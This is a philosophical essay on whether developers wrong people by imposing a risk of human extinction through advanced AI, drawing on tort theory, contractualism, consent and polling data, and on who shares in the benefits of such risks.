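In *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, Heidi Hurd (2003) holds that people are wronged only if they are damaged. If the world is deterministic, a bullet that missed by an inch was never going to hit, and calling it a risk only describes what people didn't know. She imagines a pedestrian who walks under a safe hanging over the pavement. The safe doesn't fall, and the pedestrian never learns it was there. Hurd thinks the pedestrian's life has gone no worse, so nobody has harmed or wronged her.

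Hurd separates wrongdoing, which requires a victim who has suffered harm, from culpability, which is how blameworthy the person acting is. She therefore doesn't mean that people may hang safes over pavements. The criminal law can punish people for culpability alone, as it does for reckless driving that hurts nobody. Tort law, which makes people pay for the harm they cause, has no role until someone suffers damage.

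Rowe agrees with Hurd that pure risk isn't a harm, but he thinks it can be a wrong. When a drunk driver narrowly misses a pedestrian who never notices her, she may still have violated his rights, or failed to treat him as someone to whom she owed a justification. Part of this disagreement is verbal, since Hurd admits that she uses "wrongdoing" in a technical sense. The rest is about whether the pedestrian has a complaint of his own, and it seems that he does. If he found out years later, he could reasonably expect an apology from the driver, while a stranger in another city could only disapprove of her. The idea of a wrong without a harm explains this difference, which Hurd's view leaves out.

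### Does a good outcome excuse the gamble?

If a second driver, just as drunk, hit and killed a pedestrian, most people would blame her more than the driver who missed, and a court would punish her more severely. Yet the only difference between them may be where the pedestrian was standing. People seem to deserve more or less blame because of things they couldn't control, a problem philosophers call moral luck.

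Placani thinks that when an act's outcome is still open, we should judge it more by the intentions behind it than by its expected consequences, because people control what they try to do but not what results. Hurd distinguishes culpability from wrongdoing, so she can say that the two drivers are equally culpable but only one has done wrong. This is sensible, because the dead man's family have a claim that nobody has against the lucky driver, and her luck doesn't make her driving any better.

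Extinction gives a special reason not to judge gambles by their results. If the company's system had killed everyone, nobody would have been left to blame the company. People who judged only by outcomes would therefore never blame anyone for risking extinction, because they could only review the gambles that had succeeded.

A good outcome may still be evidence that the risk was smaller than people feared, but one success is weak evidence. Suppose one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another put it at 20%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. The first expert gave success a 99% chance, and the second gave it an 80% chance. After the release goes well, the observer should raise the probability that the first expert was right from 50% to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.80), or about 55%, which leaves about a 45% chance that the second was right.

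### What the company owes the nurse

If Finkelstein is right and the company imposed an objective risk, it harmed the nurse and everyone else alive at the time. The company might argue that the medicines made up for this harm, but it couldn't deny causing it. Oberdiek would reach a similar verdict by asking what a reasonable developer would have believed before the release and how much the danger reduced the nurse's safe options. For Placani, the answer depends on whether the company failed to respect the nurse as an equal, which is harder to show because it never meant to hurt her.

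Perry and Rowe would say that the company did not harm the nurse. They could still say that it wronged her if it had no adequate justification for endangering her, and it would then owe her at least an explanation, even if she would never have thought to ask for one. On Hurd's view, the nurse has no claim against the company, but its leaders could still be culpable, and they couldn't defend themselves just by pointing out that everyone survived.

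## Should a risk be judged by each person's prospects or by how things turn out?

If a company may endanger people only with an adequate justification, we need a standard for what counts as adequate. One influential standard is contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one affected could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle because of what it would do to them personally, but not because it would lower total well-being. Contractualists identify the strongest complaint any one person has against each option, then choose the option for which that complaint is weakest.

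They therefore refuse to add up small complaints from many people. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells an example of Scanlon's. Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. The viewers' combined annoyance might exceed Jones's pain, but nobody would suffer the total. No single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so his colleagues should interrupt the broadcast.

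When an act might hurt people but isn't certain to, contractualists disagree about how strong their complaints against it are. Ex ante contractualists judge by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, so a 1% chance of death gives someone 1% of the complaint that certain death would. Ex post contractualists judge by how people fare in each outcome that might result. If somebody is sure to die, ex post contractualists count a full complaint against death, even though nobody knows in advance who will die.

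### A million children

Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), illustrates the difference with a case he calls Mass Vaccination. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, presents it as a choice among three vaccines, one of which a government must produce to stop a virus from killing a million children:

- Vaccine 1 will save every child but permanently paralyse one of each child's legs.
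- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of getting no protection and dying. Each child's result is independent of the others'.
- Vaccine 3 will leave 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 others because of their genes, and the government knows who they are.

Rüger gives a life in full health a value of 10, a life with one paralysed leg a value of 8, and death a value of 0. Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to each child, and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. A parent thinking only of her own child would choose Vaccine 2, and Frick argues that the government should make the same choice for all one million children. It could honestly tell every family, including bereaved ones, that it chose what was best for their child at the time. If it chose Vaccine 3, it couldn't say that to the 1,000 families whose children the vaccine would fail,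 so an ex ante contractualist ranks Vaccine 3 last.

An ex post contractualist considers the harms that will actually occur. Vaccine 2 will fail for about 1,000 children, who will die, and the chance that it fails for none is 0.999^1,000,000, which is practically zero. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child who loses the use of a leg, so the ex post contractualist prefers Vaccine 1 to either of the others, even though it leaves a million children with a paralysed leg.

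### Objections to both views

Mass Vaccination makes the ex ante view look sensible, but a case from Rüger makes it look unreasonable. A villain has shut 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes a bystander choose whether the villain will shoot at one box or at the other 25. The one box is made of ordinary glass, and the shot would kill the hostage inside. The other 25 have heavier glass that would stop the bullets, but flying splinters would disfigure the hostages and reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see that a woman named Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist will spare her.

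Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Shooting at the weak box gives each hostage a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed, for an expected value of about 9.62, compared with about 9.52 for shooting at the others. An ex ante contractualist must now let the villain kill whoever is in the weak box. One person is certain to die so that 25 others can avoid a fairly minor injury, which is the sort of trade contractualists set out to forbid.

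The ex ante view also strongly favours victims whose names are known. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, discusses another of Frick's cases, in which a miner, Gareth, will die in a collapsed shaft unless all the available money is spent on rescuing him. The same money would reduce each of 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Gareth's complaint is far stronger than any other miner's, so an ex ante contractualist would rescue him. Many people would agree, but an ex ante contractualist would also rescue him if there were a million other miners, even though spending the money on their safety would save 20,000 lives on average.

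Almost any activity will kill somebody if enough people take part in it, so critics say that ex post contractualism would rule out aviation and bridge building as well as the second vaccine. The view can also make the right decision depend on who makes it. Steuwer imagines a pollutant in California's groundwater that will cost each of 40 million residents a little finger. A chemical would neutralise it, but would give each resident an independent 1 in 40 million chance of death. Across the state there is about a 63% chance that at least one person will die, so an ex post contractualist may tell the state government not to use the chemical. In Santa Barbara County, which has 450,000 residents, the chance is only slightly over 1%, so the county may use it. If every local authority were that small, each would be allowed to use the chemical even though the state would not, and every resident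 would face the same risk either way.

### Attempts at repair

Frick keeps the ex ante view but requires each step of a policy to be justifiable to everyone at the time someone takes it. A rule that picked a few people at random for painful medical experiments might be in everyone's interest beforehand, because most people would benefit from the research and never be picked, but nobody could justify the experiments to an unwilling subject. Frick also admits that contractualists need help from outside their theory when the number of miners is large, and suggests that they consider people's well-being in general. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could also appeal to general well-being. He adds that this appeal wouldn't save the hostage in the opaque box, since 25 people would lose half a point each, or 12.5 in all, while the person in the weak box would lose only 10.

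Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but lets people complain about the risks they lived under as well as the harms they suffered. Every child who gets Vaccine 1 is certain to lose the use of a leg, whereas a child who dies after getting Vaccine 2 faced only a 0.1% risk. If exposure to risk is a serious enough complaint, the child who gets Vaccine 1 could have the stronger complaint overall. Suikkanen doesn't say how serious it is. He points out that some version of his theory will fit whatever verdicts people find plausible, which protects it from counterexamples but means that nobody can use it to discover which verdicts are right.

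Steuwer distinguishes doomed victims from luckless ones. If a dust cloud will kill the one Californian who has a particular gene, that person is doomed and has a full complaint, even if nobody knows who it is. If a truly random wheel will select the victim, everyone has an excellent chance of surviving, so each person's complaint is tiny. This distinction explains why the opaque boxes make no difference, since the hostage in the weak box is already in it. Steuwer accepts that it also means two vaccines with the same death rate could differ morally because one kills through a random mutation and the other through an inherited gene.

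Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, allows some adding up of people's complaints and separates two questions that other writers treat as one. Whether a person's complaint counts at all beside a stronger one depends on the worst that could happen to that person. How much it counts depends on the person's expected loss. A small risk of death therefore always counts against someone else's certain death, and enough small risks can outweigh it. But a small risk of death can't exclude lesser complaints from consideration. If a random draw will kill one Californian, each Californian faces only a small risk, so enough migraines in Texas could outweigh that death, which many people will find hard to believe.

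Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, works within the ex post view and asks whether anyone is owed a justification. Suppose someone must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The chance of killing someone is the same. Zameska would destroy the box, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists, while the box may be empty, leaving no one to whom a justification is owed. The same reasoning seems to favour destroying the box even if it might contain a hundred people. Zameska replies that anyone who refuses to add up complaints faces problems like this, which is true, but the result is still as hard to accept.

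### Killing 1% of people, or a 1% chance of killing everyone

None of these cases involves human extinction. To see what the theories imply about it, suppose a developer can release one of two AI systems with the same benefits. System A is certain to kill 80 million of the world's 8 billion people, chosen at random. System B has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion and will otherwise harm nobody. Under either system, each person has a 1% chance of dying and the expected number of deaths is 80 million.

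An ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer either system, because everyone's prospects are the same. Under Steuwer's distinction, System A would be worse if something about the 80 million, such as a gene, had already settled that it would kill them, because they would then be doomed. The distinction is less helpful with System B, whose design may already determine whether it will kill everyone. In that case either everyone is doomed or nobody is, and the developer doesn't know which.

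Ex post contractualism seemed too cautious about vaccines, but an ex post contractualist may well prefer System B, which might cause human extinction. Steuwer discusses a smaller version of this case, a gas with a 1 in 40 million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. He argues that ex post contractualists need to discount complaints when it is uncertain that anyone will die. Even the worst-off Californian then has only a tiny complaint, because there will probably be no victims. By the same reasoning, the strongest complaint against System B is only 1% as strong as the full complaint against death that someone is certain to have under System A.

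Some ex post contractualists refuse to discount complaints by their probability. The strongest complaint against either system would then be a complaint against death, and if they let numbers break ties, they would choose System A, which kills fewer people. But they would have to treat a one in a billion chance of extinction like a 1% chance, and the paralysis problem would return.

Refusing to add up complaints has a stranger result if the only way to stop the release would paralyse one person's leg. That person would lose 2 points on Rüger's scale, while a 1% chance of death amounts to a loss of at most 0.1 for anyone else. An ex ante contractualist who relied on individual complaints alone would therefore have to allow either system, and an ex post contractualist who discounts would have to allow System B. Frick could avoid this by appealing to well-being in general, and Francis by adding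 up eight billion risks of death, but both replies require giving weight to the number of people at risk.

People who are averse to catastrophe think a single disaster is worse than the same expected number of deaths spread over smaller ones, so they reach the opposite conclusion from the ex post contractualist who discounts. One simple way to express this is to let badness grow with the square of the number of deaths. System A then scores 80 million squared, or 6.4 × 10¹⁵. System B scores 1% of the square of 8 billion, or 6.4 × 10¹⁷, so it is a hundred times worse on this measure.

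Squaring the number of deaths gives the second death more weight than the first. This needs a defence, because a death is just as bad for the person who dies whether or not others die too. Steuwer uses this point against the philosopher Victor Tadros, who prefers a gamble with a 25% chance of killing nobody, a 50% chance of killing one person and a 25% chance of killing two to one certain death. Tadros thinks there is a special reason to avoid making harm certain. Steuwer objects that this gives the second death less weight than the first.

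Aversion to catastrophe can also conflict with fairness. Suppose a policy will kill one of two people, and everyone knows which. Giving each of them an independent 50% chance of death would be fairer and would keep the expected number of deaths at one, but it would create a 25% chance that both die. Fairness in outcomes favours System B, since everyone would share the same fate, whereas System A would kill some people and leave the other 7.92 billion to enjoy its benefits.

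Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve make a related argument in "Decide As You Would with Full Information!" (2013) against always choosing the option that gives everyone the best prospects. A developer with full information about System A would see that it sacrifices 80 million people for the rest. Even without full information, a developer knows that these people exist, though not who they are. Full information about System B would show either that it was good for everyone or that it was fatal to everyone, so people's interests would not conflict. This is the best reason for thinking that System B treats people more fairly, though developing it could still be reckless.

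Personal concerns don't clearly favour either system. Under System A, a family of four would have about a 3.9% chance of losing at least one member. Under System B, it would have a 1% chance of dying together, and some parents might prefer that. The clearest reason to think System B is worse is that it might leave nobody to rebuild, to hold the developer to account or to have children. This reason concerns humanity as a whole, and contractualists don't count it as anyone's complaint.

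Still, hardly anyone would let a company release a product that was certain to kill 80 million people. A developer who would never release System A but is willing to release System B has to explain the difference. It isn't enough to say that each person would probably survive System B, because the same is true of System A.

### Complaints from the future

Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who would have lived later. Longtermists think we should often do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the far future, because there could be so many of them. Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualists should mostly disagree, even if future people can complain just as we can.

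In Curran's main example, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease. A health service can either give them all a pill that removes the risk or treat Arthur, who already has the disease and would almost certainly be cured. The pill would save 5,000 lives on average, but an ex ante contractualist would treat Arthur, because nobody else's complaint comes close to his. An ex post contractualist would choose the pill if the risks were independent, since thousands of people would then die without it. But an asteroid or a rogue AI, she points out, would kill either everyone it threatened or nobody. If the disease worked like that, the ex post contractualist would have to discount each of the 100 million complaints by 99.995%, and would treat Arthur too.

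Curran acknowledges that this may count against contractualism rather than longtermism. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. If a government could either protect the city or treat one dying patient, contractualism would require it to treat the patient, even though protecting the city would save 5,000 lives on average. She replies that a long programme of disaster protection is very likely to save someone eventually, so ex post contractualists can support the programme as a whole. She doubts that this reply works for the far future, where each project changes the odds so little that no practical number of projects would make success likely.

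Curran's reply may help the critics of AI developers more than she intends. If companies released a hundred systems, each with an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance of catastrophe would be about 63%. An ex post contractualist who judged all the releases together would therefore discount the objection to them much less for the improbability of harm. Curran's examples are also about whom to help, and a person can object more strongly to someone who creates a danger than to someone who fails to remove it.

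Francis rejects the discounting itself. Suppose a lottery will kill 800 of 8 million New Yorkers, and the only alternative is to let one Californian die. Francis thinks we should obviously save the 800, so each New Yorker's 1 in 10,000 risk must count for something. It must count for just as much if all 8 million will live or die together, because the strength of one person's complaint shouldn't depend on what happens to everyone else. Francis would therefore prevent a 1 in 10,000 chance that 8 million people die rather than save 100 people from certain death. Contractualists will find this argument hard to resist, because it relies on their own insistence on considering each person separately. It would also make Systems A and B equally bad, because the 80 million expected deaths from each would count in full.

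These arguments do not show that people who would never be born can complain of extinction. Curran leaves the question open because she assumes that the number of future people stays the same whatever we do. If an AI system kills everyone, the people who would have lived in the next century will never exist, and if it doesn't, they may exist and will not have lost their lives to it. Either way, no one suffers from never having been born. Zameska argues that we owe no justification to people who we know do not and will not exist, because contractualism concerns relationships between actual people.

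Some contractualists hold a more idealised view, which counts the reasons someone would have in a given position even if nobody ever occupies it. They could let people who are never born object to extinction. But then a possible child could also object whenever a couple decided not to have one, and few people believe that such couples wrong anybody. Zameska's view is more plausible here, and it still lets contractualists condemn a gamble with extinction on behalf of the eight billion people who might die. If the loss of all later generations makes extinction worse than those deaths alone, only an impersonal view that also counts the value of lives that may never begin can explain why.

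## Can a risk to everyone be consented to?

People who freely agree to a risk usually give up their complaint against whoever imposes it. A surgeon may cut open a patient who has agreed to an operation, but the same cut without consent would be an assault. Bromwich and Millum (2013) point out that consent gives people control both to keep others from interfering with them and to change what others may do to them. If all eight billion people agreed to the risks of advanced AI, much of the case against imposing those risks would disappear.

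### What doctors have to do

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, medicine spent much of the 20th century moving away from the idea that the doctor knows best. In research, the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, called the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Doctors now have to explain what a treatment involves and what could go wrong, and the patient has to be able to understand the explanation and be free to say no. Consent that a doctor gets through lies or threats doesn't count.

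AI companies would have trouble explaining the risk to the people they ask to accept it. A surgeon can say how many earlier patients died, but an AI company has no such figures. Consent may still be possible, because volunteers in the first trial of a new drug also agree to unknown risks. Giving people the freedom to refuse is a bigger obstacle. A patient who refuses an operation avoids its risks, but a person who objects to an AI system is in as much danger as a neighbour who welcomes it, unless her objection stops the release.

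Häggström takes up a dilemma that Sven Ove Hansson posed in 2006. If each person has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead, because somebody will always refuse. Anything less than a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", so Hansson thinks it shouldn't be called informed consent. He also objects that informed consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should help shape the alternatives. People who could vote only on whether to release a finished AI system would have had no say in whether anyone built it.

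### The closest parallel

Häggström thinks the nearest comparison in the literature is geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to counter climate change. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, and nobody could opt out of the results. The Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines, say that researchers should ideally get the prior informed consent of the people their work affects. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, argues that this ideal comes from a particular view of democracy, in which a decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it took part in making it. People who prefer to leave decisions to elected representatives or markets will look for other kinds of consent.

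*The Ethics of Geoengineering*, a lecture outline of an argument by the philosopher Dale Jamieson, says that rich countries caused climate change without consulting poor ones and would probably make the decision about geoengineering too. On this argument, changing poor countries' climate without their consent would be wrong even if they benefited. *Earned Consent* (Pacaol and Tumulak, 2026) argues instead that other considerations can override consent. That may be right, but overriding someone's refusal is different from getting her agreement, and whoever does it needs some other justification.

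### Tacit consent

People sometimes agree to things without saying so. A customer who orders a meal in a restaurant agrees to pay for it. Perhaps people who use AI products accept the risks of AI in the same way.

Surveys suggest that many AI users do not accept this risk. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, 46% used AI tools at least weekly, and 64% thought either that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI or that developers should first confirm it was safe and controllable. At least 10% of the sample must therefore have used AI weekly and held one of these views. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a similar split in an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, in which 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally and 57% said it was bad for society.

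A customer who orders a meal in a restaurant tacitly agrees to pay for it, because she could have left without ordering. Someone who deletes a chatbot remains as exposed to an AI catastrophe as before, so using one shows only that she finds it useful. Her use may justify exposing her to the product's own faults, such as a wrong answer, if the company warned her about them. It can't justify endangering other people, such as a neighbour who has never used AI or her own child.

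Wong discusses another version, which infers consent from people's choices in similar situations. If they accept one technology, they supposedly accept any other that is equally risky. He objects that this requires an objective measure of risk, which is unavailable when the dangers are deeply uncertain. It also assumes that people's values stay the same over time and across areas of life. Worse, experts who claimed to know the measure could decide for everyone else without asking.

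### Paying people to accept the risk

Many workers accept dangerous jobs for higher wages. Suppose a worker will accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $1,000. At that rate, compensating eight billion people for a 1% chance of death would cost $100,000 each, or $800 trillion in total. No company could pay that, because it is several times the world's yearly output.

The real price of consent would vary from person to person. Poor people would often accept less, but someone who needs the money to feed her children is hardly free to refuse. Others wouldn't consent at any price, and money would be no use to a family that died together. AI companies do have the consent of their own employees and investors, who choose to take part and expect to gain from it, but those people can consent only to risks to themselves.

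### What rational people would agree to

A doctor who finds an unconscious patient bleeding to death operates without asking, because almost anyone would agree to be saved. Philosophers call this presumed agreement hypothetical consent. Some versions are based on what fully rational people would accept under fair conditions, while others allow for real conditions such as scarcity and unequal power.

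Wong reports the objection that people have not consented to something just because they would have. If a decision is justified because it is fair and benefits everyone, the hypothetical consent adds nothing. Reasonable people also disagree about what makes a life or a society good, so they could disagree about advanced AI even if they were all perfectly rational and agreed about the risk.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates that people alive today might gain enough from superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans, to justify even a large risk of disaster. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says "not a word about consent" and calls the omission elitist. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI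 catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Overruling them on the ground that they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalistic.

Häggström offers no survey to support his guess, and people who are already dying might answer differently. Bostrom could also reply that he was asking when superintelligence would be best for people, not who has the authority to build it. But Bostrom's comparison with surgery helps Häggström, because a surgeon who is certain that an operation is in a patient's interest still has to ask for her consent.

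A dying patient who hopes that AI will cure her might point out that she never consented to a delay. In medical ethics, a patient may refuse an operation on herself but can't demand one that endangers the rest of the ward. Still, she could die because of the delay, which is a reason not to make consent the only consideration.

Häggström admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he says might be "a bit much". He asks instead for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". He describes his 2025 paper as insisting on informed consent, but the paper concluded that informed consent was poorly suited to projects on this scale and called for democratic consent instead. A majority can give only democratic consent, because even if 60% of the world agreed, 3.2 billion people would not have agreed.

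Hypothetical consent is most useful for people who can't consent for themselves. Parents may agree to risky treatment for a sick child if it is in the child's interest, and they could accept a risk from AI on the same basis. But parents would disagree about AI, and each could consent only for their own children.

Nobody can ask people who don't exist yet to consent to a risk. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that the debate over whether future generations consent to inheritable genetic changes is so confused that informed consent gives no reason to restrict them. If the same is true of AI, critics can't object that future people haven't agreed to the risk, and developers can't claim that they have. Future people would exist to be grateful that the risk was taken only if humanity had survived it, so their gratitude is a poor defence of taking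 it.

### Deciding by vote

Citizens don't have to agree to each new tax, because a legitimate government can bind even those who voted against it. Wong describes a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer to treat geoengineering the same way, letting political institutions decide on it if they represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights.

For AI, Häggström wants elections in which the risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In August 2025 he wrote that neither condition was met. By the November 2026 midterms, the United States had moved closer to the first. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported just before the elections that fears about AI could influence them. But voters may not have felt they had much choice. In an AP-NORC poll described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 39%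 of US adults trusted neither main party to handle AI well.

People who lose a fair vote have a reason to accept the result, because they had the same say as everyone else and can campaign to reverse it. People in other countries don't have that reason. Even a unanimous vote by Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population, could not authorise a risk to Kenyans, who can't vote for Congress and have no frontier developer of their own to regulate. Kenya's government could agree to a treaty on their behalf, but a government that doesn't answer to its citizens would have a much weaker claim to consent for them.

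There are also limits on what a majority may decide. It may not vote to kill a minority. A vote to accept the risks of AI is less objectionable, because the majority would endanger itself too, but it would still be risking the lives of people who voted against it.

Leaving the decision to a few people is worse. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that because nobody knows which moral theory is correct, it is dangerous to let a small, unrepresentative group decide which risks to humanity are worth taking. The paper criticises scholars of existential risk, but its argument applies equally to AI executives and to campaigners who want to stop them.

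### The Statement on Superintelligence and the polls

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised a Statement on Superintelligence. Its supporters include the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and kept under control, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The Statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, or how anyone would measure its support.

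Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity for permission, and added, "We did". But the survey the institute had, conducted by Bryson Gillette, covered 2,000 Americans. The table compares that survey with four from September 2026, including CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

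| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How to develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable; 16% said through normal business or as quickly as possible |
| CBS News and YouGov | 2,051 US adults | Whether to slow or stop AI | Most would slow it; very few would stop it completely |
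| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 US adults | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% said too quick, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | What US AI companies should do | 30% said stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety; 47% said slow down |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed it |

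The results differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. People can want better medical software and still oppose superintelligence. AP-NORC used a panel recruited by random sampling, which makes its figures the most reliable, but it asked about pace, not about accepting a risk. The 2025 survey came closer to asking for consent, and respondents first read about both benefits and dangers. However, the Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition, publicised the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In the same month, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults and found mixed views about AI's risks and benefits.

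The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted development to go as fast as possible. If so, the 95% includes people who were unsure and people who were happy to leave superhuman AI to normal business.

A poll of two thousand people can show what a country thinks, but even a perfect poll isn't consent, because nobody has appointed the respondents to give permission on the country's behalf. They also answer quickly and often know little about the subject. Fewer than half of Bryson Gillette's respondents correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people. Researchers at the University of Maryland dealt with part of this problem in a 2025 survey on military AI, in which 1,202 US adults read briefings and arguments from both sides before answering. Their answers were better informed,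 but still did not amount to permission from the public.

More information might not win the public over. In the 2025 survey, 79% of the people who knew most about AI's abilities called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. But people who worked in AI were the most likely to support unrestricted development. Polls work better as evidence that consent is missing than as a way of giving it. A company could not plausibly claim that Americans have agreed to superintelligence when most of those asked oppose it or want proof of safety first, though these surveys don't show what the other 96% of humanity thinks.

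### Nobody consented to the printing press

Defenders of AI can reply that nobody held a vote before introducing the printing press, vaccines or electricity. Printed pamphlets inflamed religious conflict in Europe, and faulty wiring has burned down the homes of people who never chose it. Yet few people think Gutenberg wronged humanity by not asking for its consent. Häggström himself accepts that giving everyone a veto would have halted the technological progress that made the world richer.

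Societies could accept or reject vaccines and electricity gradually, as they learned what each did. Cities adopted wiring rules after fires, and regulators withdrew vaccines that proved unsafe. An existential catastrophe differs because it would leave nobody to change course. Individuals could also refuse a vaccine or live without electricity, but this is a weaker distinction because their neighbours' choices still affected them.

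A person's claim to be asked doesn't get stronger because more people are in danger. If a factory exposes one family to a 1% chance of death, each member has as much right to object as anyone facing a 1% chance of death from AI. But the family could move away, or appeal to a government that is not in danger itself. People facing a worldwide risk have nowhere to move and no outsider to appeal to. The scale of AI's risk makes it impossible to get everyone's consent, and it also removes the protections that make imposing a risk without consent tolerable in other cases.

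The reply does succeed against the view that a lack of consent always makes imposing a risk wrong. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, treats lack of consent as one of several things that make a risk harder to justify, along with the severity of the harm and whether the people deciding are the ones who benefit. An AI system with a one in a trillion chance of causing a catastrophe would not need a world vote, just as the printing press did not. But the comparison does not extend to developers who have reason to think their system might kill everyone, since Gutenberg had no reason to think that about his press.

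## Do those who bear the risk share fairly in the benefits?

When people can't consent to a risk, a fair share of the benefits might still justify imposing it on them. Nobody asks pedestrians to consent to traffic, for example, but most of them benefit from it because they also ride in cars and buy food that came by lorry. To judge whether the share is fair, we need to know who decides to impose the risk, who benefits and who is in danger.

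*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) describes a method that starts by listing the people concerned and noting whether each is a decision-maker, a beneficiary or exposed to the risk. One person can hold several roles, so the analyst then looks for troubling combinations. The last step includes weighing the risks and benefits for each individual.

### Five arrangements

Three roles can be divided among separate parties in only five ways. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) describe these in *Ethical Risk for AI*, using a scheme from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. Several of their examples involve an AI system that designs surgical tools for individual patients. The hermit in the table comes from Knutsson.

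| Arrangement | Decides | Benefits | Faces the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | A | A | A | A hermit swims for pleasure although he might drown |
| Paternalism | A | B | B | A developer controls the design of a tool that surgeons will use on a patient |
| Guarantee | A | B | A | Microsoft promises to pay its users' legal costs if work they make with certain AI tools infringes copyright |
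| Externality | A | A | B | A developer profits from the tool, while the workers who print it bear the risk of a faulty design |
| Adjudication | A | B | C | A regulator lets a company profit from a system that endangers the public |

The most troubling arrangement is an externality, in which the decision-maker takes the gains and leaves the danger to others. This gives the decision-maker a reason to take too many risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. Paternalism is less selfish, but the people the developer decides for still have to trust the developer. A guarantee is hard to object to, because the party that makes the decision also bears the risk.

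Knutsson thinks it is especially hard to justify risking great harm to someone for a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad. A driver may speed a little to get an injured person to hospital, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians, but not to make a passenger's ride more enjoyable. By this standard, a cure for cancer is a much better reason to develop AI than a more amusing chatbot. The distinction is hard to apply, though, because even an amusing chatbot relieves boredom and so isn't a pure benefit. Knutsson acknowledges this about entertainment in general.

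### At someone else's mercy

Republican political theorists (unrelated to the American party) think people are unfree if they live at another person's mercy, a condition they call domination. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind.

In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that imposing some risks is wrong because it involves domination. In these cases, one party has power over another's safety, the other can't easily escape, and the power is arbitrary, meaning the people subject to it have no control over its use. Google's testing of self-driving cars on the streets of Chandler, Arizona, is an example. In 2018, residents slashed the cars' tyres. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his family complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part in the test.

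Douglas and colleagues apply this idea to self-driving taxis. A passenger depends on the developer, but she chose to get in and the developer is accountable to her. Other road users made no such choice and can only keep the taxis off their roads by campaigning for a ban, so the developer dominates them. Laws and professional duties can prevent this if they effectively limit what the developer may do.

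People who never use AI are like those other road users, except that they can't avoid the danger by staying at home. People who do use it are only slightly better off, because choosing a chatbot doesn't give them a say in whether the company builds something more dangerous.

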